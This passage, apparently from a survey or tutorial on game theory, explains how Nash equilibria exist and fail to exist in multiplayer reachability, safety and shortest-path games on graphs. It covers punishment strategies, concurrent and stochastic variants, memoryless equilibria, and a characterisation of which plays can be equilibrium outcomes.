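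This breaks the proof. Consider the play that stays at s for ever. Player 1's remaining cost and the value of s are both +∞, so comparing them does not rule out the play. But the play cannot be the outcome of an equilibrium, because Player 1 could move to x and then reach t at a finite cost, whatever Player 2 does.

Main solves this by choosing both sides' strategies more carefully. At s, every strategy of Player 1 is optimal because the value is infinite, but Player 1 can reach the target only by moving to x. Main proves that each player has a memoryless strategy that is optimal from every vertex and also forces a visit to the target wherever the player can do so. If all players use such strategies and π never reaches player j's target, then j cannot force a visit from any vertex on π. If j deviates, the coalition can therefore keep j from ever reaching the target.

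If π does reach player j's target, the threat only has to make deviating as expensive as staying, and a finite cost is enough for that. For every number α, Main constructs a memoryless strategy of the coalition that ensures a cost of at least min(valⱼ(v), α) from every vertex v. It works as follows:

- Where the coalition can keep the token away from the target for ever, it does so.
- Elsewhere, it moves to the successor v′ for which w(v, v′) + valⱼ(v′) is largest.
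- If there is no largest sum, it moves to any successor for which the sum is at least α.

With α = 10, Player 2 could send the token from x to u₉, since 1 + 9 = 10. The strategy works because it controls the sum of the weight of the path so far and the smaller of α and the current vertex's value. Until the token reaches the target, this sum never drops below the smaller of α and the starting vertex's value. The value is 0 at the target, so the weight of the path to it must be at least as large as that lower bound.

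Suppose player j deviates at vₖ, from where π would have taken them to their target at a cost of c. The others then use the strategy for α = c + 1, so player j's cost from vₖ is at least min(valⱼ(vₖ), c + 1). Both numbers are at least c, the first because σⱼ is optimal, so deviating does not lower player j's cost. In the example, suppose Player 1 is at u₅ with 5 steps to go and returns to x, hoping to be sent to u₁. Player 2 uses the strategy for α = 6 and sends the token to u₅ or further away, so Player 1's cost from u₅ is at least 7.

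Main concludes that an equilibrium exists from every vertex of every shortest-path game with non-negative whole-number weights, on any arena. The repair is needed only if the punishers have infinitely many edges to choose from at some vertex. Otherwise, the largest sum exists and one memoryless strategy is optimal from every vertex.

### Other proofs

Brihaye, Bruyère and De Pril (2012), in *On Equilibria in Quantitative Games with Reachability/Safety Objectives*, used a quite different method to prove that equilibria exist when players want to reach their targets as soon as possible. It relies on a theorem by Harold Kuhn (1950), which Ummels recalls: every finite game in which the players take turns has an equilibrium without randomisation. Working backwards from the last decisions, and letting the player who makes each decision choose what is best for them, produces such an equilibrium.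 Games on graphs have no last decision, so the three researchers cut off the tree of all histories at a finite depth, applied Kuhn's theorem to the resulting finite tree, and extended the result to infinite plays.

The existence proof cannot simply reuse the equilibria of win/lose games, because some of them stop being equilibria when players care about the number of steps. For example, suppose Player 1 can reach a target in one step or in two, and Player 2 has no decisions to make. Both routes are equilibria if only winning matters, but the longer one is not if the number of steps matters. The proof also covers players who want to avoid a set and, if that is impossible, to delay the visit as long as possible. In the original construction, the players' memory may grow exponentially with the size of the game. Using memoryless strategies to punish players who deviate keeps the growth linear.

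Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, derive equilibria from two-player win/lose games. Instead of costs, each player needs only a consistent ranking of the possible plays. For each player and each play ρ, they consider a *threshold game*, which the player wins by achieving something strictly better than ρ against all the other players. They mainly assume that one side can always win such a game with a limited amount of memory, even when the game starts after some history. A finite automaton must also be able to recognise the histories after which a given strategy is still optimal. Under these conditions, the multi-player game has an equilibrium in finite-memory strategies. The result covers combinations that the theorem about linear costs leaves out, such as a variant of games in which a player must keep an energy supply from running out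 and also meet a long-run condition.

Le Roux and Pauly also point out a weakness of starting from optimal strategies. In one of their games, two players pass the token back and forth until Player 1 moves it to x or Player 2 moves it to y, either of which ends the game. Both players would most like to continue forever, but Player 1 prefers x to y. A hostile Player 2 would move to y, so Player 1's optimal strategy is to move to x immediately. The construction therefore produces an equilibrium in which the game ends at x, although both players would prefer to continue, and Player 2's preferences have no effect on the result.

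Alluwaym and colleagues construct equilibria without threats for the four win/lose objectives on finite arenas. Their method starts with a *leaf component*, a set of vertices that the token cannot leave and in which every vertex is reachable from every other. If all players have reachability objectives, each player chooses uniformly at random among their edges inside the leaf component. The token then almost surely visits every vertex there, so each player with a target inside wins, and the others cannot win from there.

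The algorithm then works backwards, keeping a record of who wins from each vertex it has dealt with:

- If a player can move to a vertex from which they win, they do so.
- If an edge leads to a vertex from which its owner loses, the algorithm deletes the edge, provided that the owner has another one.
- If only one edge is left and it leads to a vertex that the algorithm has already dealt with, the owner takes it.

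When none of these rules applies, the deletions have created a new leaf component among the remaining vertices, and the procedure starts again there. Safety objectives need an extra first step, in which a player who would lose if everybody moved at random, but who can stay safe in part of the leaf component, commits to doing so.

The resulting strategies are memoryless, and every player wins with probability 0 or 1. The players need no threats because the strategies form an equilibrium from every vertex, so a player who deviates only reaches another vertex where deviating does not help. In the three-vertex game where both players want to reach c, the algorithm starts at c, chooses Player 2's move from b to c and then Player 1's move from a to b, and both players win. The punishment construction could instead give the equilibrium in which neither player reaches c. Staying at a is optimal in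 Player 1's coalition game because Player 1 cannot force a visit to c from there, and Player 2 threatens to stay at b if Player 1 moves.

*A Note on the Nash Equilibria of Some Multi-Player Reachability / Safety Games* (Kehagias, 2018) proposes a much shorter proof that memoryless equilibria without randomisation exist in games that mix reachability and safety objectives and stop when the token first enters any player's target set. The proof makes later visits count for less and applies a 1964 theorem by A. M. Fink, which gives a memoryless but possibly randomised equilibrium. It then replaces each player's random choices with any one of that player's best moves at each position.

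This last step has a gap, so the argument does not establish the result. Suppose Player 2 does not care whether the token goes from x to Player 1's target or to a dead end. In Fink's equilibrium, Player 2 moves to the target, so Player 1 goes to x instead of to a more distant target. But if the arbitrary choice at x is the dead end, Player 1 would do better by going to the more distant target.

### Who proved what

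Ummels credits Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński with the original theorem, despite the gap in their proof. The theorem covers objectives that finite automata can describe, which include the four considered here. For safety objectives, Kehagias points to earlier work by Piercesare Secchi and William Sudderth (2002) on games in which each player wants to stay within a set. Main refers to a 2006 paper by Ummels for safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. Erich Grädel and Michael Ummels (2008) gave general criteria for the existence of equilibria in win/lose games.

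| Goal | Existence of an equilibrium | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński (2004); Grädel and Ummels (2008) | Main: memory depends only on the number of players |
| Safety | Secchi and Sudderth (2002); Ummels (2006) | Main: memory depends only on the number of players |
| Büchi and co-Büchi | Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński (2004); Ummels (2006) | Alluwaym and colleagues: memoryless strategies with randomisation |
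| Shortest path, finite arena | Brihaye, Bruyère and De Pril | Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe: memory grows only linearly |
| Shortest path, any arena | Main | – |

### The folk theorem

The idea of punishing deviators is older than games on graphs. It appears in the *folk theorem* for *repeated games*, in which the players play the same one-round game over and over. The theorem has several versions, but roughly, if a result gives each player more than the others could hold them down to, some equilibrium produces it. The players agree on a sequence of moves and punish anyone who departs from it. Ummels (2008) uses the same technique in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, calling it *threat strategies* or *trigger strategies*.

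In a repeated game, every round starts from the same situation, so the worst punishment for a given player is always the same, whereas on a graph it depends on where the token is. The other players may be able to make a player lose from one vertex, while that player can force a win from the next. A path is therefore stable only if the threatened punishments are strong enough to deter players at every vertex where they could leave it.

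The threats also serve a different purpose than in repeated games. In a repeated game, the players can get an equilibrium by playing an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round, and the folk theorem shows how many others there are. A game on a graph has no single round to repeat, and we use the threats to prove that an equilibrium exists. They can still support many different plays, including poor ones. Ummels notes that the algorithm of Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński may return an equilibrium in which all players lose, even when there are others in which all of them win.

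## Where the existence guarantee ends

The punishment proof assumes that players move one at a time, that each player and each coalition has an optimal strategy, and that everybody can remember who left the agreed path. Some games without these properties still have equilibria, but others have none.

### Simultaneous moves

In a *concurrent game*, all players choose their actions at the same time, and the combination of actions determines where the token moves. Such games suit systems like wireless devices that share a channel and must each decide whether to transmit without knowing what the others will do.

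*Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games* (Almagor, Alur and Bansal, 2018) gives a two-player example, the XOR game, that has no equilibrium without randomisation. Both players want to get from s to t at low cost, and each chooses action a or b. Their costs depend on whether their actions match. For instance, matching actions might cost Player 1 one unit and Player 2 two, while different actions cost Player 1 two and Player 2 one. Whatever they choose, one of them has a cost of 2 and could have reduced it to 1 by switching actions.

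The proof breaks down because the coalition game has no value. Player 2 can ensure only that Player 1 pays at least 1, because Player 1 can match any action Player 2 commits to. Player 1 also has to commit without seeing Player 2's action, and can ensure only a cost of at most 2. In a turn-based game these two numbers are equal, which is why deviating never costs less than staying. Here a player may be paying 2 when the others can threaten a cost of only 1. Almagor and colleagues show that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium without randomisation is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

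Punishing is also harder when players see only where the token goes and not which actions the others chose. Suppose the token moves to x if Players 1 and 2 both choose a, and to y otherwise. If both were supposed to choose a but the token arrives at y, Player 3 knows that somebody deviated but not who. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) handles this with a *suspect game*, in which a proposer suggests a joint move at each step and a challenger tries to show that the suggestions do not form an equilibrium. Winning strategies of the proposer correspond to equilibria of the original game. The paper uses this method to show that deciding whether an equilibrium without randomisation exists takes polynomial time for Büchi objectives but is NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives.

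Some concurrent games do have values. Avni and Murra study *discrete-bidding games*, in which the players bid whole numbers of coins for the right to move the token, and the highest bidder pays the others. In one example, four players have one coin each, and Players 1 and 2 form a coalition against Players 3 and 4. When two players tie, 1 beats 4, 4 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. Neither coalition can force a win, because the other has a winning reply to every combination of bids, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each vertex instead has a fixed ranking of the players for breaking ties, and another for distributing leftover coins, one coalition can always force a win. Avni and Murra use this to prove that such games with win/lose objectives always have an equilibrium without randomisation.

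### Concurrent games with randomisation

The XOR game has an equilibrium if both players toss a coin, since each player's expected cost is then 1.5 whichever action they choose. The game ends after one round, so Nash's theorem applies. A concurrent game that can go on forever may have no equilibrium even with randomisation.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games* (Bouyer, Markey and Stan, 2014) uses an example called *hide-or-run*. In each round, a runner either hides or runs home, while a shooter with one bullet either shoots or waits. The runner escapes by running while the shooter waits, or by hiding while the shooter uses up the bullet. The runner loses by running while the shooter shoots. If the runner hides and the shooter waits, they play another round.

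Suppose the runner only wants to escape and the shooter only wants to prevent it. If the runner runs with probability 0.01 in every round, they escape with probability at least 0.99, because they lose only if the shooter shoots in a round when they run. By choosing a smaller probability of running, they can get as close to 1 as they like, so the value is 1. But no strategy guarantees escape with probability 1. If the runner never runs, the shooter can wait forever. Otherwise there is a first round in which the runner may run, and the shooter can shoot in that round. Equilibria of zero-sum games consist of optimal strategies, and the runner has none, so there is no equilibrium.

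Small changes to the payoffs can restore an equilibrium. In the version of Bouyer, Markey and Stan, the shooter gets −1 if the runner escapes, and a play that never ends gives both players 0. If we add 1 to the payoffs of all plays that end, it becomes an equilibrium for the runner to always hide and the shooter to always shoot. The shooter then gets 0, the same as for waiting forever. Earlier authors had claimed that the shifted game also has no equilibrium, and used it to argue that reachability objectives do not guarantee one. Because that counterexample fails, *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (Hansen and Raskin, 2019) lists as open whether an equilibrium always exists when there are two players, both with reachability objectives, and no chance.

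Where no exact equilibrium exists, we can look for an *ε-equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. In hide-or-run, if the runner runs with probability ε in every round, this strategy forms an ε-equilibrium with any strategy of the shooter. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that ε-equilibria exist in all two-player *stochastic games* on finite arenas. These games combine simultaneous moves with chance.

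Only the two-player result is safe to rely on. The 2004 paper *On Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* states that any number of players with reachability objectives have an ε-equilibrium in memoryless strategies. Hansen and Raskin contradict this with a three-player reachability game that has no such equilibrium, which they derive from work by János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) describes the general existence of equilibrium payoffs with three or more players as an open problem, and *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) solves it only for a further special class.

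Secchi and Sudderth proved in 2002 that every finite concurrent game in which all players have safety objectives has an exact equilibrium, and that each player needs to remember only who has already lost. In hide-or-run, if the shooter always waits, a runner who runs with probability ε in each round escapes with probability 1 for every positive ε but never escapes when ε is 0. A safety player's probability of winning cannot drop in the limit like this, because a play avoids the set T of forbidden states if all of its finite beginnings do. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) likewise attributes failures of existence to players who can keep the play going forever while trying to improve their payoffs.

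Bouyer, Markey and Stan also prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary three-player concurrent game with rewards at its final vertices has an equilibrium. Their proof uses hide-or-run as a component of a larger game. A player who can get arbitrarily close to 1 in hide-or-run will not accept less than 1 in the rest of the game, and hide-or-run has no equilibrium. The larger game therefore has an equilibrium only if the rest of it has one that gives this player 1.

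### When there is no best strategy

A game can also lack an equilibrium when nobody moves simultaneously, and even when there is only one player. With one player, an equilibrium is just a best strategy. Suppose the player can go round a loop as often as they like before leaving. Leaving after k rounds gives a payoff of k/(k+1), and staying forever gives 0. Going round once more before leaving is always better, so no fixed k is best. Randomising does not help, because the expected payoff is still below 1 and some fixed k beats it. The game therefore has no equilibrium, but it does have an ε-equilibrium. For ε = 0.01, the player can leave after 99 rounds.

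Shortest-path games have the same problem if the arena is infinite and the weights can be arbitrarily small. *Two-person positive shortest path games have Nash equilibria in pure stationary strategies* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2024) describes a player who moves along an infinite path whose edges cost 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on. Leaving the path costs 2 at the start, 1/2 after one step, 1/8 after two, and so on. The total cost is 2, 1.5 or 1.375 for leaving after zero, one or two steps, and it keeps falling towards 4/3 without reaching it. Main's theorem for infinite arenas avoids this problem by requiring whole-number weights, since any nonempty set of non-negative whole numbers has a smallest element.

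Hansen and Raskin recall that turn-based games without chance always have an exact equilibrium if the payoffs take only finitely many values. For other Borel payoffs, a theorem by Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman guarantees only ε-equilibria.

### Strategies without memory

On finite arenas, Alluwaym and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs stationary equilibria, which do not use the memory that punishment requires. These equilibria are also *subgame-perfect*, meaning that they remain equilibria after every history, even one that the players would never produce.

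The theorem covers reachability objectives, safety objectives and some *Muller objectives*. A Muller objective is a list of vertex sets, and a play satisfies it if the set of vertices that the play visits infinitely often is on the list. For each set on the list, the theorem requires the list to also contain all its supersets or all its subsets. Büchi objectives meet this condition because they stay satisfied when a play visits more vertices infinitely often, and co-Büchi objectives meet it because they stay satisfied when a play visits fewer.

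The equilibria may require players to randomise. In an example by Alluwaym and colleagues, players a to f stand in a circle in alphabetical order, and whoever has the token passes it to one of their two neighbours. Three players want the token to leave their neighbourhood, and three want to keep it there.

| Player | Goal |
|---|---|
| a | reach c, d or e |
| c | reach e, f or a |
| e | reach a, b or c |
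| b | stay within a, b and c |
| d | stay within c, d and e |
| f | stay within e, f and a |

Suppose first that all three reachability players pass the token in the same direction, a to b, c to d and e to f. Player b can stay safe only by returning it to a, since c would send it on to d. Similarly, d returns it to c and f to e. If the token starts at a, it moves between a and b forever and a loses. But a could win by passing it to f, who would send it on to e.

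Otherwise, two reachability players pass towards the same neighbour. Because of the symmetry, we can assume that a and c pass to b, and e passes to f. Player f must return the token to e, since a would send it on to b. Player d loses whatever they do, which leaves two possibilities:

- If d passes to c, then e can win by passing to d. At present e passes to f and keeps getting the token back, so e gains by deviating.
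- If d passes to e, then a could win through f, and c could win through d. Player b returns the token to one of them, who then exchanges it with b forever and loses. That player gains by deviating.

So no positional profile is an equilibrium from every vertex. Alluwaym and colleagues also rule out positional subgame-perfect equilibria by adding a starting vertex from which the token can go to any of the six players. They do not rule out a positional Nash equilibrium from a single starting vertex. For example, if d passes to e and the token starts at f, it moves between f and e forever. Player e loses whatever it does, because both its neighbours return the token.

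Randomisation gives an equilibrium from every vertex. If each player chooses a neighbour by tossing a coin, the token almost surely visits all six players. The reachability players win and the safety players lose, and no safety player can prevent this alone. Whether positional equilibria always exist when all players have reachability objectives, or all have safety objectives, is still open.

Randomisation is unnecessary if the token can never leave a target or an unsafe vertex. Each such vertex then forms its own leaf component with only one possible move. In any other component, the token reaches neither targets nor unsafe vertices, so any fixed choice works. Alluwaym and colleagues therefore obtain a positional subgame-perfect equilibrium, which also proves the result that Kehagias had tried to prove in a different way.

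For more complicated Muller objectives, even stationary equilibria may not exist. In another example, Player 1 repeatedly chooses between a and b, and Player 2 between c and d. If each settles on one choice, Player 1 wins with a and c or with b and d, and Player 2 wins otherwise. Any player who keeps varying their choice loses, whether or not the other does too.

Suppose both players use stationary strategies. If neither randomises, the loser can win by switching to their other choice. If only one randomises, that player loses and can win by settling on the right choice. If both randomise, either can win by settling on one choice. In this game, the losing sets rather than the winning ones are closed under taking supersets or subsets. Alluwaym and colleagues conclude that their theorem cannot extend to any larger class in the standard hierarchy of Muller objectives. Equilibria with finite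 memory still exist in all these games.

### Two players and three or more

Positional equilibria are easier to find with two players. Hansen and Raskin give a short argument for turn-based games without chance in which each player has a reachability or safety objective. If one player can force a win, that player does so with a positional strategy, and the other plays a best positional reply. If neither can, each has a positional strategy that makes the other lose, and these two strategies form an equilibrium.

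For shortest paths, Boros and colleagues prove that two players always have a positional equilibrium on a finite arena if all weights are positive. Each player has their own weights, but both want to reach the same final vertices. If both players can keep the token away from these vertices from the start, doing so is an equilibrium in which both costs are infinite. If neither can do this from any vertex, all values are finite, and the proof measures how much each move loses compared with the value:

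lossᵢ(u, v) = wᵢ(u, v) + valᵢ(v) − valᵢ(u)

The equations for the values imply that player i's loss is never negative at their own vertices and never positive at the opponent's, and that at least one edge out of every vertex has loss 0. The losses along a path to the target add up to player i's cost minus the value of the starting vertex, so a lower total loss means a lower cost.

Each player chooses an edge with loss 0 for themselves at each of their vertices. These edges cannot form a cycle, because the losses around a cycle add up to its weight, which is positive. The path from the start therefore reaches a final vertex. Both players keep these choices on the path, but at vertices off the path they switch to an edge with loss 0 for the opponent. A player's loss can now be negative only where the opponent moves along the path. A player who deviates can keep some of these gains but cannot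 add new ones, so deviating never helps. The remaining cases, in which only one player can block the other or a player can block only from some vertices, need a longer argument.

With two players, this works because a player who finds the token off the path knows that the other player moved it there. With three players, the same vertex might require punishing Player 1 in one situation and Player 2 in another, and a positional strategy cannot do both. Boros and colleagues point to a three-player game with positive weights that has no positional equilibrium. They also cite two-player games without one, in which a cycle has total weight zero for one player or some weights are negative.

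Similar limits apply to *terminal games*, in which each player ranks the final vertices and all endless plays count as a single further outcome. With two players, a positional equilibrium always exists. Endre Boros, Vladimir Gurvich and three co-authors (2018) found a three-player game with no stationary equilibrium. The theorem of Alluwaym and colleagues does not cover this game, because its players distinguish more outcomes than winning and losing.

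### Chance vertices

Suppose the token moves at random from some vertices and each player wants to maximise their probability of winning. Turn-based games with the four win/lose objectives still have equilibria in which no player randomises. The players can still tell who deviated, since everybody knows which vertices are random. However, stationary equilibria may no longer exist.

Hansen and Raskin show this with two players who both have safety objectives. The players take turns choosing whether to continue or try to quit, and an attempt to quit fails with probability 1/4. If Player 1 tries to quit, both win with probability 1/2 and both lose with probability 1/4. If Player 2 tries, both win with probability 1/4 and both lose with probability 1/2. Each time Player 2 continues, Player 2 loses with probability 1/4, but the game goes on for Player 1. If the game never ends, Player 1 wins.

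| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 wins with probability | Player 2 wins with probability | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never quits | never quits | 1 | 0 | Player 2 |
| never quits | always quits | 1/3 | 1/3 | Player 1 |
| always quits | always quits | 3/5 | 3/5 | Player 2 |
| always quits | never quits | 2/3 | 8/13 | Player 1 |

Quitting with some fixed probability does not produce an equilibrium. If Player 2 quits with any positive probability, the game almost surely ends, and Player 1 should always quit because Player 1's attempts have better odds. But then Player 2 should never quit, in which case Player 1 should never quit either, and then Player 2 should quit.

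One bit of memory is enough for an equilibrium here. Player 1 always quits, and Player 2 continues until they have lost, then always quits. Quitting can't hurt Player 2 at that point, and the threat of it stops Player 1 from waiting for an endless play. Players 1 and 2 win with probabilities 43/65 and 8/13. The game also has stationary ε-equilibria, for example when Player 1 always quits and Player 2 quits with probability ε.

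Chance affects reachability games differently, by allowing expected payoffs between 0 and 1. A vertex that leads to a player's target with probability 2/3 and to a dead end otherwise is worth 2/3 to that player. Three-player terminal games with non-negative payoffs and no stationary equilibrium can therefore be converted into reachability games that also have none.

Even when stationary equilibria exist, they may be impractical. In *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, Asadi, Brice and colleagues (2025) recall known four-player games in which players need irrational probabilities to meet given payoff requirements. They also construct a five-player game in which some probabilities must be double-exponentially small, so the number of digits after the decimal point grows exponentially with the size of the game. They therefore accept ε-equilibria that meet the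 requirements up to ε, because floating-point numbers of reasonable length can describe those strategies.

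## Which plays can be equilibrium outcomes

The existence proof starts from the play that the players' optimal strategies produce. It uses optimality only to ensure that, wherever a player could leave the play, their remaining cost is at most their value in the coalition game. A play is the outcome of an equilibrium exactly when it has this property, so we can recognise equilibrium outcomes from the play and the values of the coalition games, without searching for strategies.

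### The condition for shortest paths

Let π = v₀v₁v₂… be a play in a shortest-path game on a finite arena. It is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium from v₀ if and only if

costᵢ(vₖvₖ₊₁…) ≤ valᵢ(vₖ)

for every player i and every vertex vₖ of player i that comes before π's first visit to i's target. In their paper on relevant equilibria, Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues prove this for games in which every edge has weight 1. Main allows any non-negative whole-number weights, which may differ from player to player.

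*Why the condition is necessary.* Suppose the inequality fails for player i at vₖ, and take any strategy profile with outcome π. Player i can keep to their strategy until the token gets to vₖ and then switch to an optimal strategy of their coalition game. The path up to vₖ stays the same, so its weight w(v₀…vₖ) does too. From vₖ onward, player i pays at most valᵢ(vₖ), however hostile the others' strategies are. Player i's new cost is therefore at most

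w(v₀…vₖ) + valᵢ(vₖ) < w(v₀…vₖ) + costᵢ(vₖvₖ₊₁…) = costᵢ(π),

and the deviation is profitable. We assumed nothing about the other players' strategies, so no threat could have made π stable.

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose the inequality holds wherever it applies. The players follow π and punish anyone who leaves it, as in the existence proof. That proof used the optimality of player i's own strategy only to show that i's remaining cost on π is at most the value, which we now assume. The rest of the proof still applies, so i does not gain by deviating.

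The condition covers only player i's vertices, but it implies the same inequality at the other players' vertices before the target. At another player's vertex v, valᵢ(v) is the largest of the sums w(v, v′) + valᵢ(v′), so if the inequality holds at the next vertex of the play, it also holds at v. We can therefore work backwards from i's next vertex or from the target. If π reaches neither, the other players alone choose the rest of the path and miss the target, so the value is +∞ and the inequality holds. In particular, it holds at v₀, so no player's equilibrium cost exceeds their value at the start.

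The condition makes the equilibrium outcomes of the three-vertex game easy to find. Both players want to reach c at the lowest possible cost, and every edge has weight 1. Player 1's value at a is +∞, because Player 2 could stay at b forever, so Player 1's inequality always holds. Player 2's value at b is 1, so Player 2 has to move to c as soon as the token arrives at b. The equilibrium outcomes are therefore the play that stays at a forever and every play that waits at a for zero or more rounds and then goes straight to c. Both players have the same cost in each of them, and the possible costs are 2, 3, 4 and so on, and +∞. We found the equilibrium with cost 3 earlier by having Player 2 insist on one round of waiting, and Player 2 could insist on a thousand rounds in the same way.

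### Two equilibria that nobody can rank

We can now check the two equilibria of Main's two-player game against the condition. Player 1 chooses at v₀ between the shared target and v₁, where Player 2 chooses between Player 1's private target and a dead end. Player 1's value at v₀ is 3, the cost of the direct route, and Player 2's value at v₁ is +∞.

| Play | Costs of Players 1 and 2 | Player 1 at v₀ | Player 2 at v₁ | Equilibrium outcome? |
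|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀, shared target | 3 and 3 | 3 ≤ 3 | never there | yes |
| v₀, v₁, Player 1's target | 2 and +∞ | 2 ≤ 3 | +∞ ≤ +∞ | yes |
| v₀, v₁, dead end | +∞ and +∞ | +∞ > 3 | +∞ ≤ +∞ | no |

Player 1 prefers the equilibrium with costs 2 and +∞, and Player 2 prefers the one with costs 3 and 3, so they would disagree about which to play even if they could talk beforehand. Player 2's value at v₀ is also +∞, because a hostile Player 1 would move to v₁. In each equilibrium, then, one player does no better than they could have forced alone, while the other does better.

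### Why the value at the start is not enough

A play may not be an equilibrium outcome even if every player does at least as well as their value at v₀, as a game from Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues shows. Player 2 owns v₀ and Player 1 owns v₂, and the players want to keep the number of steps low.

| From | Owner | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Player 2 | to v₁ (3 steps), to v₂ (1 step) |
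| v₂ | Player 1 | to v₃ (1 step), to v₄ (2 steps) |

The vertices v₁, v₃ and v₄ lead back to v₀, in one step from v₁ or v₃. Player 1's targets are v₃ and v₄, and Player 2's are v₁ and v₄.

Consider the play that goes from v₀ through v₂ to v₄, where both players arrive after 3 steps. Player 2 could have guaranteed arrival in 3 steps by going to v₁, so Player 2 gets their value. Player 1's value at v₀ is +∞, because Player 2 could move back and forth between v₀ and v₁ forever. Neither player therefore does worse than their value at v₀.

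At v₂, however, Player 1 still has 2 steps to go and could reach v₃ in 1. Player 1 gains by deviating at v₂, and the token reaches their target before Player 2 can respond, so the play is not an equilibrium outcome.

Another play visits v₁ first, returns to v₀ and then goes through v₂ to v₃. Player 2 reaches a target after 3 steps, which matches their value at v₀, and has no further condition to meet when the token returns to v₀. At v₂, Player 1 has 1 step left, which matches the value there. This play is an equilibrium outcome, although Player 1 needs 6 steps instead of 3 and Player 2 is no better off.

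A player's value at v₀ is what the player can secure from there if all the others play against them. But the others pursue their own goals, and they may move the token to a vertex where the player can secure much more. From then on, the player will not accept less. The early existence proof fails for the same reason in Ummels's counterexample, where Player 2 can force nothing at the start but makes the last decision.

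### Winning and losing

With a win/lose objective, the inequality fails only if a player loses from a vertex where they could have forced a win. This gives the following conditions, which hold on finite and infinite arenas alike:

- *Reachability, Büchi and co-Büchi:* π is an equilibrium outcome if and only if, for every player i who loses on π, no vertex of π belongs to the winning region Wᵢ.
- *Safety:* the same condition applies, but only to the vertices up to the first one that i has to avoid.

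If π avoids a losing player's winning region, punishment deters that player, as the existence proof showed. Main also proves the converse for the first condition. If π visits a losing player's winning region, the player can switch to a winning strategy there, and for reachability, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, winning from a later vertex means winning the whole play.

Safety differs because a player cannot make up for a visit to a forbidden vertex. Suppose the only path from v₀ passes through a vertex x that Player 1 must avoid and then loops forever at a vertex y. Player 1 loses, even though y itself is safe and belongs to W₁. The reachability condition would reject the game's only play and wrongly imply that the game has no equilibrium, when the play is an equilibrium because Player 1 has no other play to switch to.

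In the three-vertex game where both players only want to reach c, W₁ = {c} and W₂ = {b, c}. If the token stays at a forever, both players lose, but the token never enters W₁ or W₂. If it stays at b forever, Player 2 loses even though the token is in W₂. If it reaches c, both players win. The equilibrium outcomes are therefore the plays that stay at a and those that reach c, as we found by checking each profile.

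On finite arenas, the same rule determines which plays can be equilibrium outcomes for all five goals. At each vertex the play visits before the history has settled a player's result, that player's remaining cost must not exceed their value at that vertex. Brice calls a characterisation of this kind "folklore".

*Randomised strategies.* The condition applies to a single play, but players who randomise may produce many. Ummels shows that randomising makes little difference for objectives that do not depend on any finite beginning of the play, such as Büchi and co-Büchi. If a randomised equilibrium makes certain players win with probability 1 and certain others win with probability 0, some equilibrium without randomisation does the same.

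In a randomised equilibrium, player i could play as before until the token enters Wᵢ, then switch to a winning strategy. This would raise i's probability of winning by the probability that the original play enters Wᵢ and i loses. No player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so that probability is 0. The same is true of every player, so almost every play meets the condition, and we can pick one of them as the outcome of an equilibrium without randomisation.

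The result does not extend to winning probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose Player 1 always wins and chooses whether Player 2 wins or loses. By randomising, Player 1 can give Player 2 any probability of winning, and each choice gives an equilibrium. Without randomisation, Player 2's probability of winning can only be 0 or 1.

### Infinite arenas and simultaneous moves

On an infinite arena, comparing costs with values is not enough to tell whether a play is an equilibrium outcome. A vertex can have value +∞ even though the player can force a visit to the target from it, as we saw with the play that stays at s forever.

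Main therefore treats the players who reach their target separately from those who do not:

- If π never reaches i's target, then π must not contain any vertex from which i can force a visit to the target, at whatever cost.
- If π does reach it, then i's remaining cost must be at most the value at every vertex up to the first visit.

In the example with s, suppose that Player 2's target is s, so Player 2 has nothing to gain after the start. Player 1's cost in an equilibrium from s can then be any whole number from 3 upwards, but never +∞. It is 3 if Player 1 goes to x at once and Player 2 sends the token to u₁, one step from the target. It increases with each round that Player 1 waits and with each extra step between the target and the vertex Player 2 chooses.

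The extra condition is unnecessary if every vertex has only finitely many outgoing edges. Suppose player i has a strategy that forces a visit to their target from v, and consider the tree of all histories it allows, with each branch ending at the target. No branch is infinite, because an infinite branch would be a play that misses the target. Since every vertex of the tree has finitely many successors, the tree is finite by Kőnig's lemma. Player i's value at v is therefore at most the largest weight of a branch, which is finite. So a value of +∞ always means that the coalition can keep the token away from the target forever.

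*Efficient Energy Distribution in a Smart Grid using Multi-Player Games* (2016) uses a similar characterisation for concurrent games in which the players see one another's actions. It replaces an n-player game with n two-player games, each between one player and a coalition of the others. It assumes that the coalition chooses its actions first, because a deviator responds to strategies the others have already fixed. With this order of moves, each player in the XOR game has a value of 1, but no combination of actions keeps both players' costs at or below 1.

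### The guaranteed floor

An equilibrium guarantees each player at least the result they could force alone against everybody else, both at the start and at every later vertex until their result is settled. No better guarantee follows from the player's goal and the arena alone. For example, suppose v₀ is a target for every player except i. The others have nothing left to gain, so only player i's inequality matters. If i plays optimally and the others play an optimal hostile strategy, i's remaining cost equals the value at every vertex, so this play is an equilibrium outcome in which i's total cost is the value at v₀.

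Player i may do better than their value in every equilibrium of a particular game, but only because the other players act in their own interest. For example, if Player 1 never has a turn and Player 2 can either take the token to a target they share or avoid it forever, Player 1's value is +∞, but the token reaches the target in every equilibrium.

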